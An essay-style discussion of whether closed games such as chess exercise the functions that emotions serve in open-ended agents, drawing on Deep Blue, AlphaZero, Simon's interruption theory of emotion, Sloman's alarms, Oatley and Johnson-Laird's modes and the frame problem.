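# Whether closed games exercise the functions that emotions serve in open-ended agents

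## The argument from game-playing machines and what makes a game closed

In 1997 Deep Blue, a computer built by IBM, beat the reigning world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, in a six-game match. In 2016 AlphaGo, a program from the company DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol, one of the strongest human Go players. Neither machine had any part that corresponded to enjoyment, fear or ambition, and some writers on artificial intelligence take this as evidence that high competence does not need emotion. But according to an older line of thought in psychology and AI research, emotions serve practical functions for an agent with many needs in an unpredictable world. They interrupt the agent when something urgent turns up, set its priorities, pick out what is relevant, select its goals and bind it to others. Emotion in this sense is defined by its role in controlling thought and action, not by how it feels,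 so whether machines feel anything is a separate question.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares make the argument from chess in *Anthropomorphism and Mechanomorphism*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They write that Deep Blue did not enjoy chess or want to prove itself the best. A rising human player who suddenly lost those motives "would be crippled; a necessary gear would have been ripped out". Deep Blue was not crippled, because its way of playing "had no place for that gear". They cite no study for the claim about the human player, though it seems plausible. They are criticizing a mistake by Kasparov, who said in 1989 that no machine would ever beat him and described intuition and imagination as things a machine could not have. In their view, he pictured a chess machine as a human player with parts missing, which is like expecting a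 robotic arm to fail because it has no blood.

In another part of the supplement, *Curiosity Isn't Convergent*, Yudkowsky and Soares make the wider claim that emotions are one way of doing certain jobs, and that other mechanisms can do them too, often better. For example, curiosity moves people to investigate things, but a machine could instead estimate how useful information is likely to be and investigate when the estimate is high enough. They extend the point to boredom, honour and friendship, but their working examples are chess programs, Deep Blue and the modern Stockfish, which is "neither happy nor sad" and beats everyone. The other emotionless minds they describe, such as one that wants only to fill the universe with titanium cubes, are imaginary.

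*The Chess Master and the Computer* (Kasparov, 2010) counts the ability to work hard for days on end without losing focus as a talent in its own right. A human player's passion for chess presumably helps with that, since it brings them to the board and keeps them there for years while other things compete for their time. Deep Blue had nothing else to do. IBM's staff decided that it would play chess, and Kasparov recalls that IBM shut the project down after the 1997 match. Perhaps the machine did without emotion what people do with it. Or perhaps chess never required what emotion does for people in the rest of life, and we can learn nothing about that from the victory. Kasparov quotes the British AI researcher Igor Aleksander, who similarly called Deep Blue a triumph for programmers but no rival to the intelligence "that helps us to lead our lives".

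### How a game program chooses a move

*Learning to Play* (Plaat, 2026), a textbook on game programs, traces their classic design to a proposal that Alan Turing published in 1952. The program searches ahead through the moves available now, the opponent's replies, the replies to those, and so on. An evaluation function then scores how good each position looks at the point where the search stops. The program works backwards from these scores, assuming that each side always picks the move that is best for itself, and plays the move that leads to the best score. It needs the evaluation because the search cannot reach the end of the game, since chess allows something like 10<sup>120</sup> different games, according to Kasparov.

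Deep Blue ran this design on special hardware. It examined some 200 million possibilities a second by Kasparov's account, or two billion by Yudkowsky and Soares's. Yudkowsky and Soares call its evaluation simple, even dumb, while Campbell, Hoane and Hsu (2001), who describe the machine's design, list "a complex evaluation function" among the reasons for its success. Chess experts had tuned the evaluation, as Gigerenzer (2023) points out in *Psychological AI*, so the machine already contained a good deal of human judgement about what matters in a position before the match began.

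The general term for such an evaluation is a value function. It estimates how well things will turn out from a given situation, measured by the final objective, which is whatever counts as success in the task. In chess, that is the result of the game.

Deep Blue's builders put its value function together with expert help. AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program, learned one by playing against itself. Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017), in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, gave it the rules and no other knowledge of chess. A neural network with adjustable parameters θ takes in a position and puts out two things: a probability *p* for each possible move, and a value *v*, its estimate of the final result. A search then plays out continuations from that position, favouring moves that the network rates highly and that the search has not yet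 tried often, and produces a better set of move probabilities, π. When the game is over, the rules give it a score *z*, which is −1 for a loss, 0 for a draw and +1 for a win. Training adjusts θ to make the following quantity smaller:

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \pi^{\top}\log p + c\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

The first term grows as the network's predicted result gets further from the actual result. The second falls as the network's move probabilities get closer to those produced by the search, and the third, weighted by a constant *c*, penalizes large parameters. The adjusted network plays the next games, and the cycle repeats.

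After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, AlphaZero was stronger than Stockfish, then a champion chess program. The fully trained version lost none of its 100 games against Stockfish. It examined about 80,000 positions a second, compared with Stockfish's 70 million.

Everything AlphaZero learned about good and bad positions derives from *z*, the final result of each game, which the rules determine. A program of this kind never has to decide whether winning is worth the effort or whether something other than chess needs doing.

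### The features of a closed game

Chess players don't face those questions because chess is a closed game, meaning a task whose objective, rules, permitted actions and end are fixed before play starts and can't be changed by the player. Chess also has two features that are common in closed games but aren't part of the definition. First, everything that matters is on a list known in advance (the position, whose turn it is, the clock and a few facts about earlier moves). Second, nothing happens outside the turns, so the board stays the same while a player thinks.

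An open-ended agent, by contrast, has several needs or aims and acts in a world that changes unpredictably and that nobody has fully specified for it. A person at work on an ordinary day is an example.

Other games fall in between. Kasparov contrasts chess, where both players always have all the information, with poker, where hidden cards and variable stakes bring in chance, bluffing and managing risk. In the video game StarCraft, opposing sides build and fight in real time on a map that each can see only in part. In the board game Diplomacy, seven players negotiate in private, promise each other whatever they like, and then reveal their written orders all at once.

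| Feature | Chess | Poker | StarCraft | Diplomacy | A working day |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective given | Yes | Yes | Yes | Mostly: the rules define a win, but players may rank draws differently | No: several aims, some vague |
| Rules and actions fixed | Yes | Yes | Yes | Orders yes, talk no | No |
| What matters listed in advance | Yes, all in view | Listed, partly hidden | Listed, partly hidden | Pieces yes, promises and motives no | No |
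| Nothing happens outside the turns | Yes | Yes | No: play is continuous | Partly: bargaining goes on between moves | No |
| Definite end | Yes | A hand yes, an evening's play no | Yes | Yes, often by agreement | Partly: the day ends, the work carries over |

These grades are judgements, and several are debatable. Still, the columns do not give a single order from closed to open. StarCraft is as closed as chess in its objective, rules and end, but an attack can arrive while the player is busy elsewhere on the map, which never happens in chess. Poker hides more information than chess, but play still stops until the player acts. A closed game is not necessarily easy, since hidden cards make a game harder to play well even though it remains clear what playing well means.

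### Small worlds and large ones

Decision theory has a distinction close to this one. In *The Foundations of Statistics*, Savage (1972; first published 1954) introduces his theory with a cook making an omelette. Five good eggs are in the bowl, and a sixth, which may be rotten, is still in its shell. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer to inspect it, or throw it away. With three acts and two possible states of the egg, the problem fits into a table of six consequences, and the cook can choose by comparing them. Savage called a problem reduced to about this size a small world. Gigerenzer more formally defines a small world as one where all future states and their consequences are perfectly known, and a large world as one where they are imperfectly known, or unknowable because they change in unexpected ways.

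Savage associated the method with the proverb "Look before you leap". The opposing proverb is that you can cross a bridge when you come to it. He thought it would be ridiculous to apply the method to a whole life, since nobody could survey every policy and every state of the world in advance. He added that it is beyond human power even "to plan a picnic or to play a game of chess" in this way.

The remark makes it awkward to use chess as the model of a small world, and the economist Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, seems to contradict it when he says that a game counts as a small world in Savage's sense "almost by definition". But Binmore has in mind what the rules specify, while Savage has in mind what a player can actually work through. According to his son, Sam Savage (2020), in *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy*, he meant by small worlds those in which one could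 list every bridge one might meet, along with the chances of meeting it. The rules of chess make such a list possible in principle, but nobody can write it out. The same was true of draughts until the computer scientist Jonathan Schaeffer and his program Chinook solved it. The rules of draughts haven't changed, but for Chinook the game is now a small world in practice too.

Smallness therefore depends partly on who is playing. *Learning in a Small/Big World* (2020) defines a world as small when *N*/*M* is small, where *N* is the world's complexity and *M* is the number of memory states available to the decision-maker. It shows that ignoring some possibilities altogether and learning about the rest can be best in a big world but never in a small one. By that test, chess is big even for machines. AlphaZero beat Stockfish while examining about a thousandth as many positions, which Silver and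 colleagues attribute to its focus on the most promising lines. So a chess program already has to do some of the selecting that a big world requires.

Chess lacks the other source of largeness, unexpected change, because its pieces and rules are fixed. Gigerenzer illustrates such change with Google Flu Trends, a system that Google's engineers built to estimate visits to the doctor for flu from search queries. They trained it on data from 2003 to 2007, when flu came in winter and went away in summer. In the spring of 2009 swine flu arrived out of season, and the system's estimates were too low for months. The engineers added more variables, and later versions gave estimates that were too high. From 2007 to 2015 its average error was 20 per cent, while a rule that simply repeated the most recent week's figure would have been off by 9 per cent. Some of Gigerenzer's other illustrations of what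 AI finds hard, such as the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, have dated quickly, and Google Flu Trends is itself an old and fairly crude system. But it still shows how a system trained on past data can fail when conditions change unexpectedly.

### Simon on the structure of chess

Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, doubted that anyone could draw a firm line here at all. Simon (1973), in *The Structure of Ill Structured Problems*, collected the conditions that people had proposed for calling a problem well structured:

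1. There is a definite test for a solution, and a mechanical way of applying it.
2. The solver can represent the starting state, the goal and every state in between.
3. It can represent the moves, including illegal ones that it might merely consider.
4. It can represent any knowledge it may acquire about the problem.
5. If the problem involves acting on the outside world, the representation predicts the effects of action with complete accuracy.
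6. All of this takes only a practicable amount of computation and search.

Designing a house meets almost none of these criteria for a well-structured problem. The architect begins with no definite test for the right house and no limit on which materials to consider (Simon's list includes ice and camel's hides). Simon argued that chess, too, is much less well structured than it looks. A best move exists in principle, but a real program has to choose the move that scores highest on an approximate evaluation, and that move may lose. The program cannot take a move back, and an unforeseen reply forces it to calculate again. Simon concluded that choosing a single move can pass for a well-structured problem, but playing a whole game means "continually redefining what the problem is".

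He sketched a program to show how this happens. Its memory holds a great many features of positions, each tied to a move worth considering, and any given position calls up only a few of them. The problem that the program is effectively working on therefore shifts from move to move. Simon described the architect in the same terms: a problem solver busy with some tidy local task, and alongside it a mechanism that notices things, fetches relevant knowledge from memory and can interrupt the work in progress. (Interruption was also at the centre of the theory of emotion that he had published six years earlier.)

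Simon's argument helps Yudkowsky and Soares more than it hurts them. If a game of chess already contains much of what makes other problems ill structured, then success at chess without emotion is some evidence about those problems too. Simon inferred that AI would need no new kinds of mechanism to deal with ill-structured problems, and suggested that they might differ from well-structured ones only in the amount of relevant knowledge.

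That last suggestion seems too strong, given Simon's own example of the architect. A chess player struggles because a move has too many consequences to follow. The architect has this difficulty too, but he also has a client who has not fully decided what to ask for. A larger memory would not settle the goals, which Simon grants will remain "quite incompletely specified" even after all the architect's conversations with the client.

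The later history of computer chess supports the same point. In 1996 Kasparov beat an early version of Deep Blue. In remarks reprinted by Yudkowsky and Soares, he explained that he had steered for positions that gave the machine no concrete goal to calculate towards, where it "drifts planlessly and gets into trouble". IBM's response included doubling the processing power, and the next year Deep Blue won. Engineering could fix the machine's apparent lack of purpose because the final objective had been there all along, and the machine needed only better means of finding the intermediate aims that would serve it. Since Simon's conditions measure a problem against the power of its solver, one can say that chess has become better structured since 1973 without any change in its rules, whereas faster computers have not helped the architect's client decide what they want.

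Closure comes in degrees, and a game can be closed in one respect but not in another. How much of what is relevant a player can survey depends on the player's abilities as well as on the game. In chess, however, the objective is given whatever the player's abilities, so in that respect chess is as closed as a task can be. We may therefore learn a fair amount from a machine's victory at chess about how an agent can find what is relevant without emotion, but much less about how it could come to have its aims.

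## Emotion as interruption and priority control in Herbert Simon's account

Simon developed his theory of emotion in response to the psychologist Ulric Neisser, who argued in 1963 that computer programs did not think as people do. Neisser wrote that human thinking is part of a long process of growth and development, never entirely loses its connection with feelings, and nearly always serves many motives at once. Most programs of the time served one top-level goal. In *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, Simon (1967) agreed with this description and asked what programs would need to meet Neisser's objections about motives and feelings, leaving growth for another paper. He said that his subject was human behaviour, not the capabilities of computers, but his theory of human thinking took the form of programs, some of which played chess.

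### A processor that does one thing at a time

Simon assumed that the mind is basically a serial processor, able to do only a few things at a time. He pointed to the narrow span of human attention. Memorising a pair of unfamiliar nonsense syllables, for example, takes a person about 30 seconds, and they can do little else meanwhile. He also argued from engineering that parts which work in parallel and depend on each other need a serial coordinator. That argument looks weaker today, when large neural networks do a great deal in parallel. But the theory can rest on the more modest premise that an agent cannot pursue all its aims at the same moment, since a person, for example, cannot walk to two places at once.

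The obvious way to run a serial processor is through a hierarchy of routines. In Simon's example, someone walking to the 1400 block of a street alternates between two routines, walking a block and crossing an intersection. Walking a block consists of a step with the left foot, a step with the right, and a test for whether the block has ended. Each step serves a routine, which serves a larger one, and so on up to the program at the top.

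This gives the behaviour a single purpose, which human behaviour often lacks. Simon gives the counterexample of a speaker who wants to inform an audience but also watches their faces, and may be trying to please them, impress them or earn their love. Hunger or a sudden movement can also interrupt a person, even if it has nothing to do with their current goal.

### How much Simon explains without emotion

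A routine needs a rule for when to stop, and Simon described four. It can stop on achievement, as when it finds a move that leads to checkmate. It can stop when it finds a good enough option, such as a move that wins at least a pawn, which Simon called satisficing. It can stop out of "impatience" when a set time runs out, perhaps taking the best option so far, or out of "discouragement" when a certain set of methods has failed. The last two are named after feelings, but they are only stopping rules. Simon noted that chess programs already used rules of these kinds.

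Once routines can stop, a serial processor can serve several needs by queuing them. If hunger arises while the agent is busy, eating waits until the current task ends. The queue works only if meeting all the needs takes up a small part of the agent's time and the agent feels each need long enough before it becomes a matter of survival. So hunger has to start while the body still has enough stored food to last the time it usually takes to find more. A need that recurs regularly, such as sleep, can have a fixed slot instead.

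A single goal can also contain several criteria. Simon's gentleman at dinner wants to satisfy his hunger with legally bought roast beef, eaten with a knife and fork, while wearing a dinner jacket. All of these criteria help determine when the task is done, so there is no reason to single out one as the goal. Similarly, when choosing a move, the chess programs considered the protection of pieces, their development, control of the centre and the opponent's freedom to move, and they considered only legal moves. Simon saw no reason why they couldn't have aesthetic criteria as well. He thought that programs looked single-minded largely because their criteria were too simple, not because they lacked the basic mechanisms for serving several motives.

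None of this involves emotion. Simon writes that a serial processor can respond to multiple needs "without requiring any special mechanisms to represent affect or emotion". So if emotions set priorities, as the older line of thought holds, they do so only in special cases. On Simon's account, weighing the safety of a pawn against control of the centre does not require emotion, so a chess program that does this is not using a substitute for emotion.

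Unlike the chess program's criteria, which all serve the result of the game, the gentleman's criteria of a dinner jacket and a full stomach need not serve any common aim. *A proposal for a study of motive processing* (Beaudoin and Sloman, 1991) lists among the basic features of human motivation that people have several independent motives, which cannot all be derived from one top-level goal. Simon shows how a processor can take such motives in turn or satisfy them together, but he says little about how it should trade one off against another when it can do neither.

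### Urgent needs

The queue is inadequate when something cannot wait. Simon wrote that a leisurely response is adequate in "a mild, benign environment" but not always in the real world. An agent that has to meet deadlines needs an interrupt system. Some process must monitor for urgent conditions continuously, or almost continuously, while other work goes on, and it must be able to set that work aside. The agent may then resume the work later or abandon it. EPAM, a program that simulated rote learning, already had a rudimentary interrupt system. It learned syllables that appeared one after another on a rotating drum, and it could stop learning one syllable to attend to the next.

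Simon distinguished three classes of urgent need in people:

- events in the surroundings, such as a loud noise that warns of danger
- needs of the body, when some supply is about to run out
- associations in memory, such as a thought that arouses anxiety

Bodily needs show how the interrupt system and the queue work together. Each drive grows stronger the longer the need goes unmet, and it generally grows faster for things the body stores less of, so thirst usually rises faster than hunger. A need can wait in the queue until its drive passes a certain threshold, when it becomes urgent and interrupts the current activity. Its priority can therefore change as time passes, even if nothing in the surroundings has changed.

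Simon equated emotion with interruption, writing in his conclusion of "an interruption mechanism, that is, emotion". A sudden, intense stimulus replaces a person's current goals with new ones, arouses the body through the autonomic nervous system (which controls heart rate, for instance), and comes with a feeling. Simon thought the replacement of goals caused the arousal, and the arousal caused the feeling. He cited evidence that animals still behave emotionally after losing most of the connections between the central and autonomic nervous systems. Oatley and Johnson-Laird (1987) later placed their own theory in the same tradition.

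Equating emotion with interruption fits fear much better than it fits some other emotions. Simon conceded that his theory probably does not cover the intense emotion people can feel when listening to music, because that arousal does not come from an interruption.

Simon also held that interruptions usually help. A trained soldier who hears approaching aircraft stops what he is doing and carries out an elaborate and useful series of actions. But if an intense stimulus persists, it may keep interrupting the response it set off.

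### Learning, and other people

Learning makes a familiar situation less emotional in two ways. Fewer interruptions are needed, and the response to each is less likely to cause another. A beginner on a bicycle who tries to hold a conversation keeps breaking off to attend to the road, and tends to overcorrect a wobble and so cause another. With practice, the rider can talk while riding because balancing is built into the activity and no longer has to interrupt it, and can correct a wobble without causing a new one. Simon concluded that emotion goes with urgent needs that arise unexpectedly and in unfamiliar circumstances. Learning can also fail, and a person who does not meet an urgent need and suffers for it may respond more hastily and less well the next time.

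Interruptions also affect what an agent learns. A hungry rat that gets a shock while looking for food in a maze can learn where the shock comes from, though this has nothing to do with food. Simon predicted that a hungrier rat would be harder to interrupt and would learn less about things unrelated to food. He contrasted this with how people learn chess. A novice starts to notice the opponent's threats once he learns that he must protect his own pieces while attacking. This new criterion is enough to direct his attention without an interruption.

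Simon thought that any satisfactory theory had to explain why dealings with other people are so full of emotion. He attributed this to other people being the most active and most important part of a person's environment. Anyone who works with others has to keep up with their reactions in real time while getting on with the task. As people grow up, they learn to recognise more signs in others that call for an interruption, which should make social life more emotional. But they also learn to predict what others will do, which should make it less emotional, as when an experienced salesman finds customers less stressful.

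Simon admitted that his theory therefore makes no definite prediction about the net effect. He thought, from common observation, that emotionality grows through adolescence and then gradually declines. The theory fits that pattern, but it would fit the opposite pattern too, so the pattern is not much evidence for it. The theory also explains why one person's frown can stop another in mid-sentence, but not why people form lasting ties. Chess also involves another person, but the opponent makes one move at a time, after the player has finished thinking, so the moves don't interrupt that thinking.

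### What an interrupt is worth

The alternative to an interrupt is polling, which means checking for new events only at chosen moments. Simon gives no figures for comparing the two, but a simple example shows how much polling can miss. Suppose an agent thinks in blocks of 60 seconds and checks for dangers only between blocks. Dangers arrive at random moments, and the agent can deal with a danger only if it checks within 10 seconds of its arrival. It therefore catches only the dangers that arrive in the last 10 seconds of a block, which is one in six.

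The agent can do better by checking more often, but each check takes time. The figures below assume that a check takes one second.

| Time between checks | Share of dangers caught | Share of time spent checking |
|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds | 1 in 6 | 1.7% |
| 30 seconds | 1 in 3 | 3.3% |
| 20 seconds | 1 in 2 | 5% |
| 10 seconds | All | 10% |

Checking every 10 seconds instead of every 60 takes up an extra 300 seconds of the agent's thinking time an hour. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how common and how serious the dangers are. If one danger arrives every hour on average, the extra checks catch five-sixths of a danger an hour that the agent would otherwise miss, or one for every six minutes of thinking lost. They are therefore worth making only if missing a danger does more harm than losing six minutes of thinking.

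An interrupt could catch every danger without these regular stops if something else keeps watch. But interrupts can also waste time. If the watching takes no thinking time but the agent needs 30 seconds to resume its task after a false alarm, ten false alarms an hour would use up 300 seconds, as much as the extra polling did.

More generally, let dangers arrive at an average rate λ, let each missed danger cost *L*, let the deadline be *D* and let the agent think in blocks of length *T*, where *T* is longer than *D*. An interrupt that costs *C* per unit of time is better than checking between blocks when

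$$\lambda L\left(1 - \frac{D}{T}\right) > C$$

The left side is zero if no dangers arrive, if missing them does no harm, or if the deadline is as long as the block. In the last case, Simon's leisurely queue is enough. The dangers must also be unpredictable, since an agent that knew when they were coming could arrange to finish a block just before they arrived.

Simon's third condition, having several needs, is less strict than the other two. Several needs make it more likely that an urgent matter will be unrelated to the current task. But a general who only wants to win one battle may also have to stop planning an attack on the left because the right is giving way. The agent must have more than one thing to attend to, but these may all be subgoals of a single final objective.

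The formula also shows that a faster thinker has less use for interrupts. If the agent could do its 60 seconds of thinking in 10, it would catch every danger simply by checking between blocks. Simon's own definition leaves room for this kind of substitute, since he allows the watching to consist of a single processor switching rapidly between the task and the lookout. That is very frequent polling under another name. (Programs that play real-time video games generally look at the game at short intervals in this way.)

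In chess, nothing happens outside the turns, so λ is zero while a player is thinking. A program with a perfect interrupt system would play no better than one without, and it might play slightly worse if monitoring for interrupts used computing time.

There are two apparent exceptions. The clock keeps running during a player's turn, but it runs predictably, so a stopping rule of the kind Simon called impatience can deal with it. A program may also discover something important mid-search, such as that the move it ranks best loses a rook. Changing course at once would save time, but the discovery will still hold when the program finishes the line it is working on, as long as it takes the discovery into account before it moves. Hunger or a frightening noise can interrupt a human player, but these interruptions serve the player's other needs and, if anything, harm the chess.

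No outside events interrupt a chess program, so its winning without emotion does not show that an agent can manage interruptions without emotion.

### The cost of a sensitive alarm

False alarms are hard to eliminate without also missing real threats. The book chapter *Emotions and desires as interrupts*, which restates Simon's theory in modern AI terms, illustrates this with a burglar alarm. If its designer rewards it only for detecting burglars, it will go off at the slightest hint of one and wake everybody at night. If the designer then adds a very large reward for avoiding false alarms, it will never go off. The best setting between these extremes depends on how bad a burglary or a poor night's sleep would be for the particular household, so no setting is best everywhere. Human fear seems badly set for modern cities, where people tend to fear snakes and spiders more than cars.

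A person also cannot turn the alarm down when it becomes a nuisance, because an interrupt that deliberate thought could always overrule would be useless in an emergency. Fear of a harmless insect can therefore disrupt a good long-term plan. The chapter extends the theory to desire, which can seize a person's attention when an opportunity turns up, such as a favourite brand of chocolate in a supermarket. It traces the need for emotion to limits on information and computing power, and suggests that an agent with neither limit might not need it.

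### Sloman's objection

The philosopher and AI researcher Aaron Sloman took up Simon's theory but concluded that emotions are by-products of the mechanisms that redirect an agent's activity. Sloman and Croucher (1981), in *Why robots will have emotions*, described emotions as the result of interactions among motives, beliefs and perceptions, in which one motive can disturb the processes that another has started. They argued that a robot with limited resources in a fast-changing world would need mechanisms for detecting urgent needs and redirecting its activity, and that these mechanisms would inevitably make emotional states possible. Some readers concluded that an intelligent robot would need emotions, but Sloman (2004), in *What Are Emotion Theories About?*, calls this a misreading, since needing the mechanisms does not imply needing the emotional states. He had already written in an online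 post, *Emotions* (1990), where he credited Simon with the key idea, that the mechanisms generate such states only "incidentally".

Sloman (2001), in *Beyond Shallow Models of Emotion*, explains the point with an analogy from computing. An operating system that runs several programs at once is very useful, but under heavy load it can start "thrashing", spending more time moving data in and out of memory than doing useful work. A fault that prevented the computer from running more than one program at a time would end the thrashing, but also the benefits of running several. Nobody would infer that a good operating system needs a thrashing mechanism. A computer with more memory thrashes less and works better.

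In Sloman's design for a mind, an "alarm" does the interrupting. It is a fast and rather stupid pattern recogniser that can redirect the whole system. He suggests that many human emotions involve alarms of this kind. But he points out that AI programs often use pattern recognisers to choose which possibilities to explore and to redirect processing, and that these "can operate without generating any emotions". He adds that if an agent's slower and more intelligent parts worked faster and had better information, the alarm would not need to override them, as happens in the example above when the blocks of thinking get shorter.

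The design includes a filter that protects careful thinking from interruption, and its threshold can rise when work is urgent and intricate. Sloman explains some typically human emotions, such as infatuation and humiliation, as a partial loss of control over attention. He also notes that many theories of emotion imply, often inadvertently, that all emotions are brief. Grief and jealousy can last for years, dormant most of the time, and return when something brings them to mind. A theory that equates emotion with interruption explains the return of grief better than its persistence while dormant.

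Alvarado, Adams and Burbeck (2002), in *The Role of Emotion in an Architecture of Mind*, reply that emotion itself does this coordinating. In their view, a mind with several layers of control needs one general mechanism that can influence all of them, and designers who leave it out must foresee every possible conflict between processes and write a response to each. They accept that the mechanism could be called something else, but its function would be the same. They also cite experiments in which changing people's emotional state affected their memory, perception and attention. Good moods helped with learning and problem-solving, a result they think neither alarms nor conflicts over resources explain well.

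Part of this dispute is about words. In *More about the significance of mental perturbance*, the blogger luccogzest quotes the cognitive scientist Margaret Boden praising a 1996 paper by Sloman and two colleagues. She took its message to be that no complex intelligent system can do without emotions, which she described as "controlling and scheduling mechanisms". Boden called the mechanism "emotion", whereas Sloman reserves the word for the disturbance that the mechanism can produce. If an emotion is whatever serves a certain function in controlling thought and action, then the alarm serves that function, and Alvarado and her colleagues are right that a new label makes no difference. But Sloman is right that an agent could have the alarm and not panic.

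The remaining engineering dispute is whether an agent needs one general mechanism or could manage with many special ones. The argument from unforeseen conflicts has some force for an open-ended agent, because nobody can list in advance everything that might compete for its attention, but much less for a chess program, whose designers know from the rules what can happen and when. The experiments on mood show that emotion affects how people think, but not whether a machine would need anything similar to think well.

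## Later theories of emotion, relevance and motivation

Simon's theory explains why a sudden noise interrupts someone, but not why they may still be on edge ten minutes later. *Towards a Cognitive Theory of Emotions* (Oatley and Johnson-Laird, 1987) tried to explain both. In its example, a person watching television alone in an empty house hears a door open. The fright interrupts the viewing and then keeps the person wary for a while. On their account, an emotion replaces one priority with another and keeps the new one in place until the person has dealt with it or given it up.

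### Modes and junctures

Oatley and Johnson-Laird describe the mind as a set of partly independent processors, each with its own goal. The processors can exchange structured messages with content, such as "someone has come in through the back door". A signal with no content can also spread through the whole system, much as a hormone does, activating some processors and shutting down others. Oatley and Johnson-Laird call the resulting state a mode. The signal works fast because no part of the mind has to interpret it, so a frightened person is ready to run before working out who has come in.

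These signals occur at junctures in a plan, when the person's estimate of its chance of success changes, consciously or not. Oatley and Johnson-Laird match five basic emotions to five kinds of juncture. The last column below adds the nearest equivalent in chess.

| Emotion | Juncture | Response | Nearest equivalent in chess |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happiness | Subgoals are being achieved | Carry on, adjusting the plan as needed | An attack is working |
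| Sadness | A major plan fails or a goal is lost | Do nothing, or look for a new plan | The attack has failed |
| Anxiety | Something threatens self-preservation | Stop, watch closely or escape | A threat to the king |
| Anger | Something frustrates the current plan | Try harder or attack | The opponent blocks the attack |
| Disgust | Something tastes foul | Reject it or withdraw | None |

An emotion mode narrows the options but still leaves a choice. A frightened mammal can freeze, run or fight, whereas an insect tends to respond to a fixed cue with a fixed action. Oatley and Johnson-Laird grouped the AI planning programs of 1987 with the insects because those programs had one main goal and responded only to anticipated cues.

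Modes are useful in a task with several goals, frequent surprises and too little time to think each surprise through, and in an agent whose parts cannot share all their information. Chess mostly lacks these conditions, but it does have junctures, and Deep Blue had a rule for one kind. If the score of its best move fell sharply during a search, the machine could continue past its normal search time into what its designers, Campbell, Hoane and Hsu, called "panic time". An anxious person similarly stops and pays closer attention, but a simple rule about the clock was enough for Deep Blue.

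Outside a game, a juncture can lead a person to question the goal as well as the plan. Oatley and Johnson-Laird distinguish such global difficulties from local ones, which a person can patch while keeping to the plan. To an experienced programmer, a bug is a local difficulty and may even be enjoyable. A novice who does not know what to type when a computer is waiting for input may start to wonder whether they are stupid, whether other people will think so, and whether learning the system is worth the effort. A failed attack never becomes a global difficulty for a chess program, because the program has no way to abandon the goal of winning.

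### The frame problem

A change of mode helps only if the agent has noticed the right thing, and it is hard to explain how any agent does that in a world full of detail. This is called the frame problem. The AI researchers John McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described its original form in 1969, as a technical question about logic. A program that reasons about an action has to know what the action changes and also the enormous number of things it leaves alone. AI researchers now have adequate methods for this, at least in narrow domains. Philosophers broadened the question to ask how an agent brings to mind the few things it knows that matter now, without going through everything else.

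Daniel Dennett's *Cognitive Wheels* (1984) illustrates the problem of judging relevance with a story about three robots. The first robot's spare battery is on a wagon in a room with a time bomb. The robot pulls the wagon out, but the bomb is on the wagon too. The robot knew this but failed to work out that the bomb would come along, and the bomb goes off. Its designers build a second robot that deduces the consequences of its actions before acting. It has just proved that moving the wagon will not change the colour of the walls when its bomb goes off too. The third robot sorts consequences into relevant and irrelevant ones. It is still outside the room, identifying thousands of irrelevant consequences to ignore, when the bomb goes off again.

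The third robot fails because it takes time to establish that something is irrelevant. An agent that has to examine each fact before ignoring it saves no time by ignoring it. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this "Hamlet's problem: when to stop thinking". *Fodor's Frame Problem and Relevance Theory* (Sperber and Wilson, 1996) describes it as the "loosest and grandest" of the many versions of the frame problem.

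### Emotions as limits on what an agent considers

Ronald de Sousa proposed in *The Rationality of Emotion* (1987) that emotions spare people the third robot's fate by "controlling the salience of features of perception and reasoning". An emotion limits what a person notices, which inferences they draw from a potentially infinite number, and which options they seriously consider. He compared this to a visual illusion in which two lines of equal length still look unequal after one has measured them. Philosophers call vision encapsulated because what the viewer knows does not change what they see. De Sousa thought that emotions temporarily have a similar effect on thinking, so that a frightened person considers ways of escape and ignores most of what they know.

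Majeed, in *What Can Information Encapsulation Tell Us About Emotional Rationality?*, agrees that emotions pick out what is salient but thinks they can do this without encapsulation. Emotions feel good or bad and mark their objects accordingly, which is enough to draw attention to some things over others. Encapsulation prevents the person's beliefs from overriding the result. Majeed imagines an aesthete who believes in appreciating beauty wherever possible and is walking down a dark alley. Despite this belief, fear makes her attend to an unfamiliar noise rather than to the yellow light of a streetlamp on the wet pavement. Encapsulation can also leave someone jealous at the slightest hint of infidelity, even when they know that their jealousy is ruining the relationship.

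Dylan Evans (2004) put the idea in terms of search and called it the search hypothesis of emotion. A person deciding what to do can consider each possible action, then its consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on indefinitely. Evans argued that emotions provide the right strategy for exploring this tree of possibilities and the right test for when to stop. A chess program explores a tree of the same form. An agent needs emotions for this purpose only if it faces more possibilities than it can examine in the time available, and chess presents far more.

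Ransom, in *Why Emotions Do Not Solve the Frame Problem*, notes that Evans does not explain how emotions would determine which branch to explore first. They could direct the search to the option that arouses the strongest feeling, but only if the person already has feelings about the option itself, perhaps from having experienced its consequences before. Otherwise the person would have to examine the consequences to find out how they feel, which is the search that emotion was supposed to shorten.

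### Does the right emotion require knowing what is relevant?

Ransom's main objection relies on a distinction between recognising what situation one is in and deciding what matters within it. An empty milk carton matters to someone in a supermarket with money to spend. It matters much less if they are about to go on holiday, and not at all if an earthquake has just started.

Ransom argues that people cannot use emotions to identify the situation they are in, because the right emotion depends on the situation. A knife that is useful in the kitchen is frightening in a mugger's hand. Darwin observed that soup in a man's beard is disgusting, although neither soup nor beards are disgusting by themselves. On this view, something else must identify the situation before the appropriate feeling can arise, so emotion plays no part in identifying it.

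One reply is that some emotions need no such preparation. A rabbit that sees a swooping hawk runs away, whatever it was doing before. Ransom answers that few things are as consistently bad for people as hawks are for rabbits, and that running away by reflex is not the flexible intelligence that the frame problem is about. Majeed, developing an idea from de Sousa, replies instead that evolution and upbringing have set people's emotional biases in advance. De Sousa wrote of "paradigm scenarios", the early situations in which a child learns what to feel about different things. People therefore do not have to work out each time that strange noises in the dark deserve attention.

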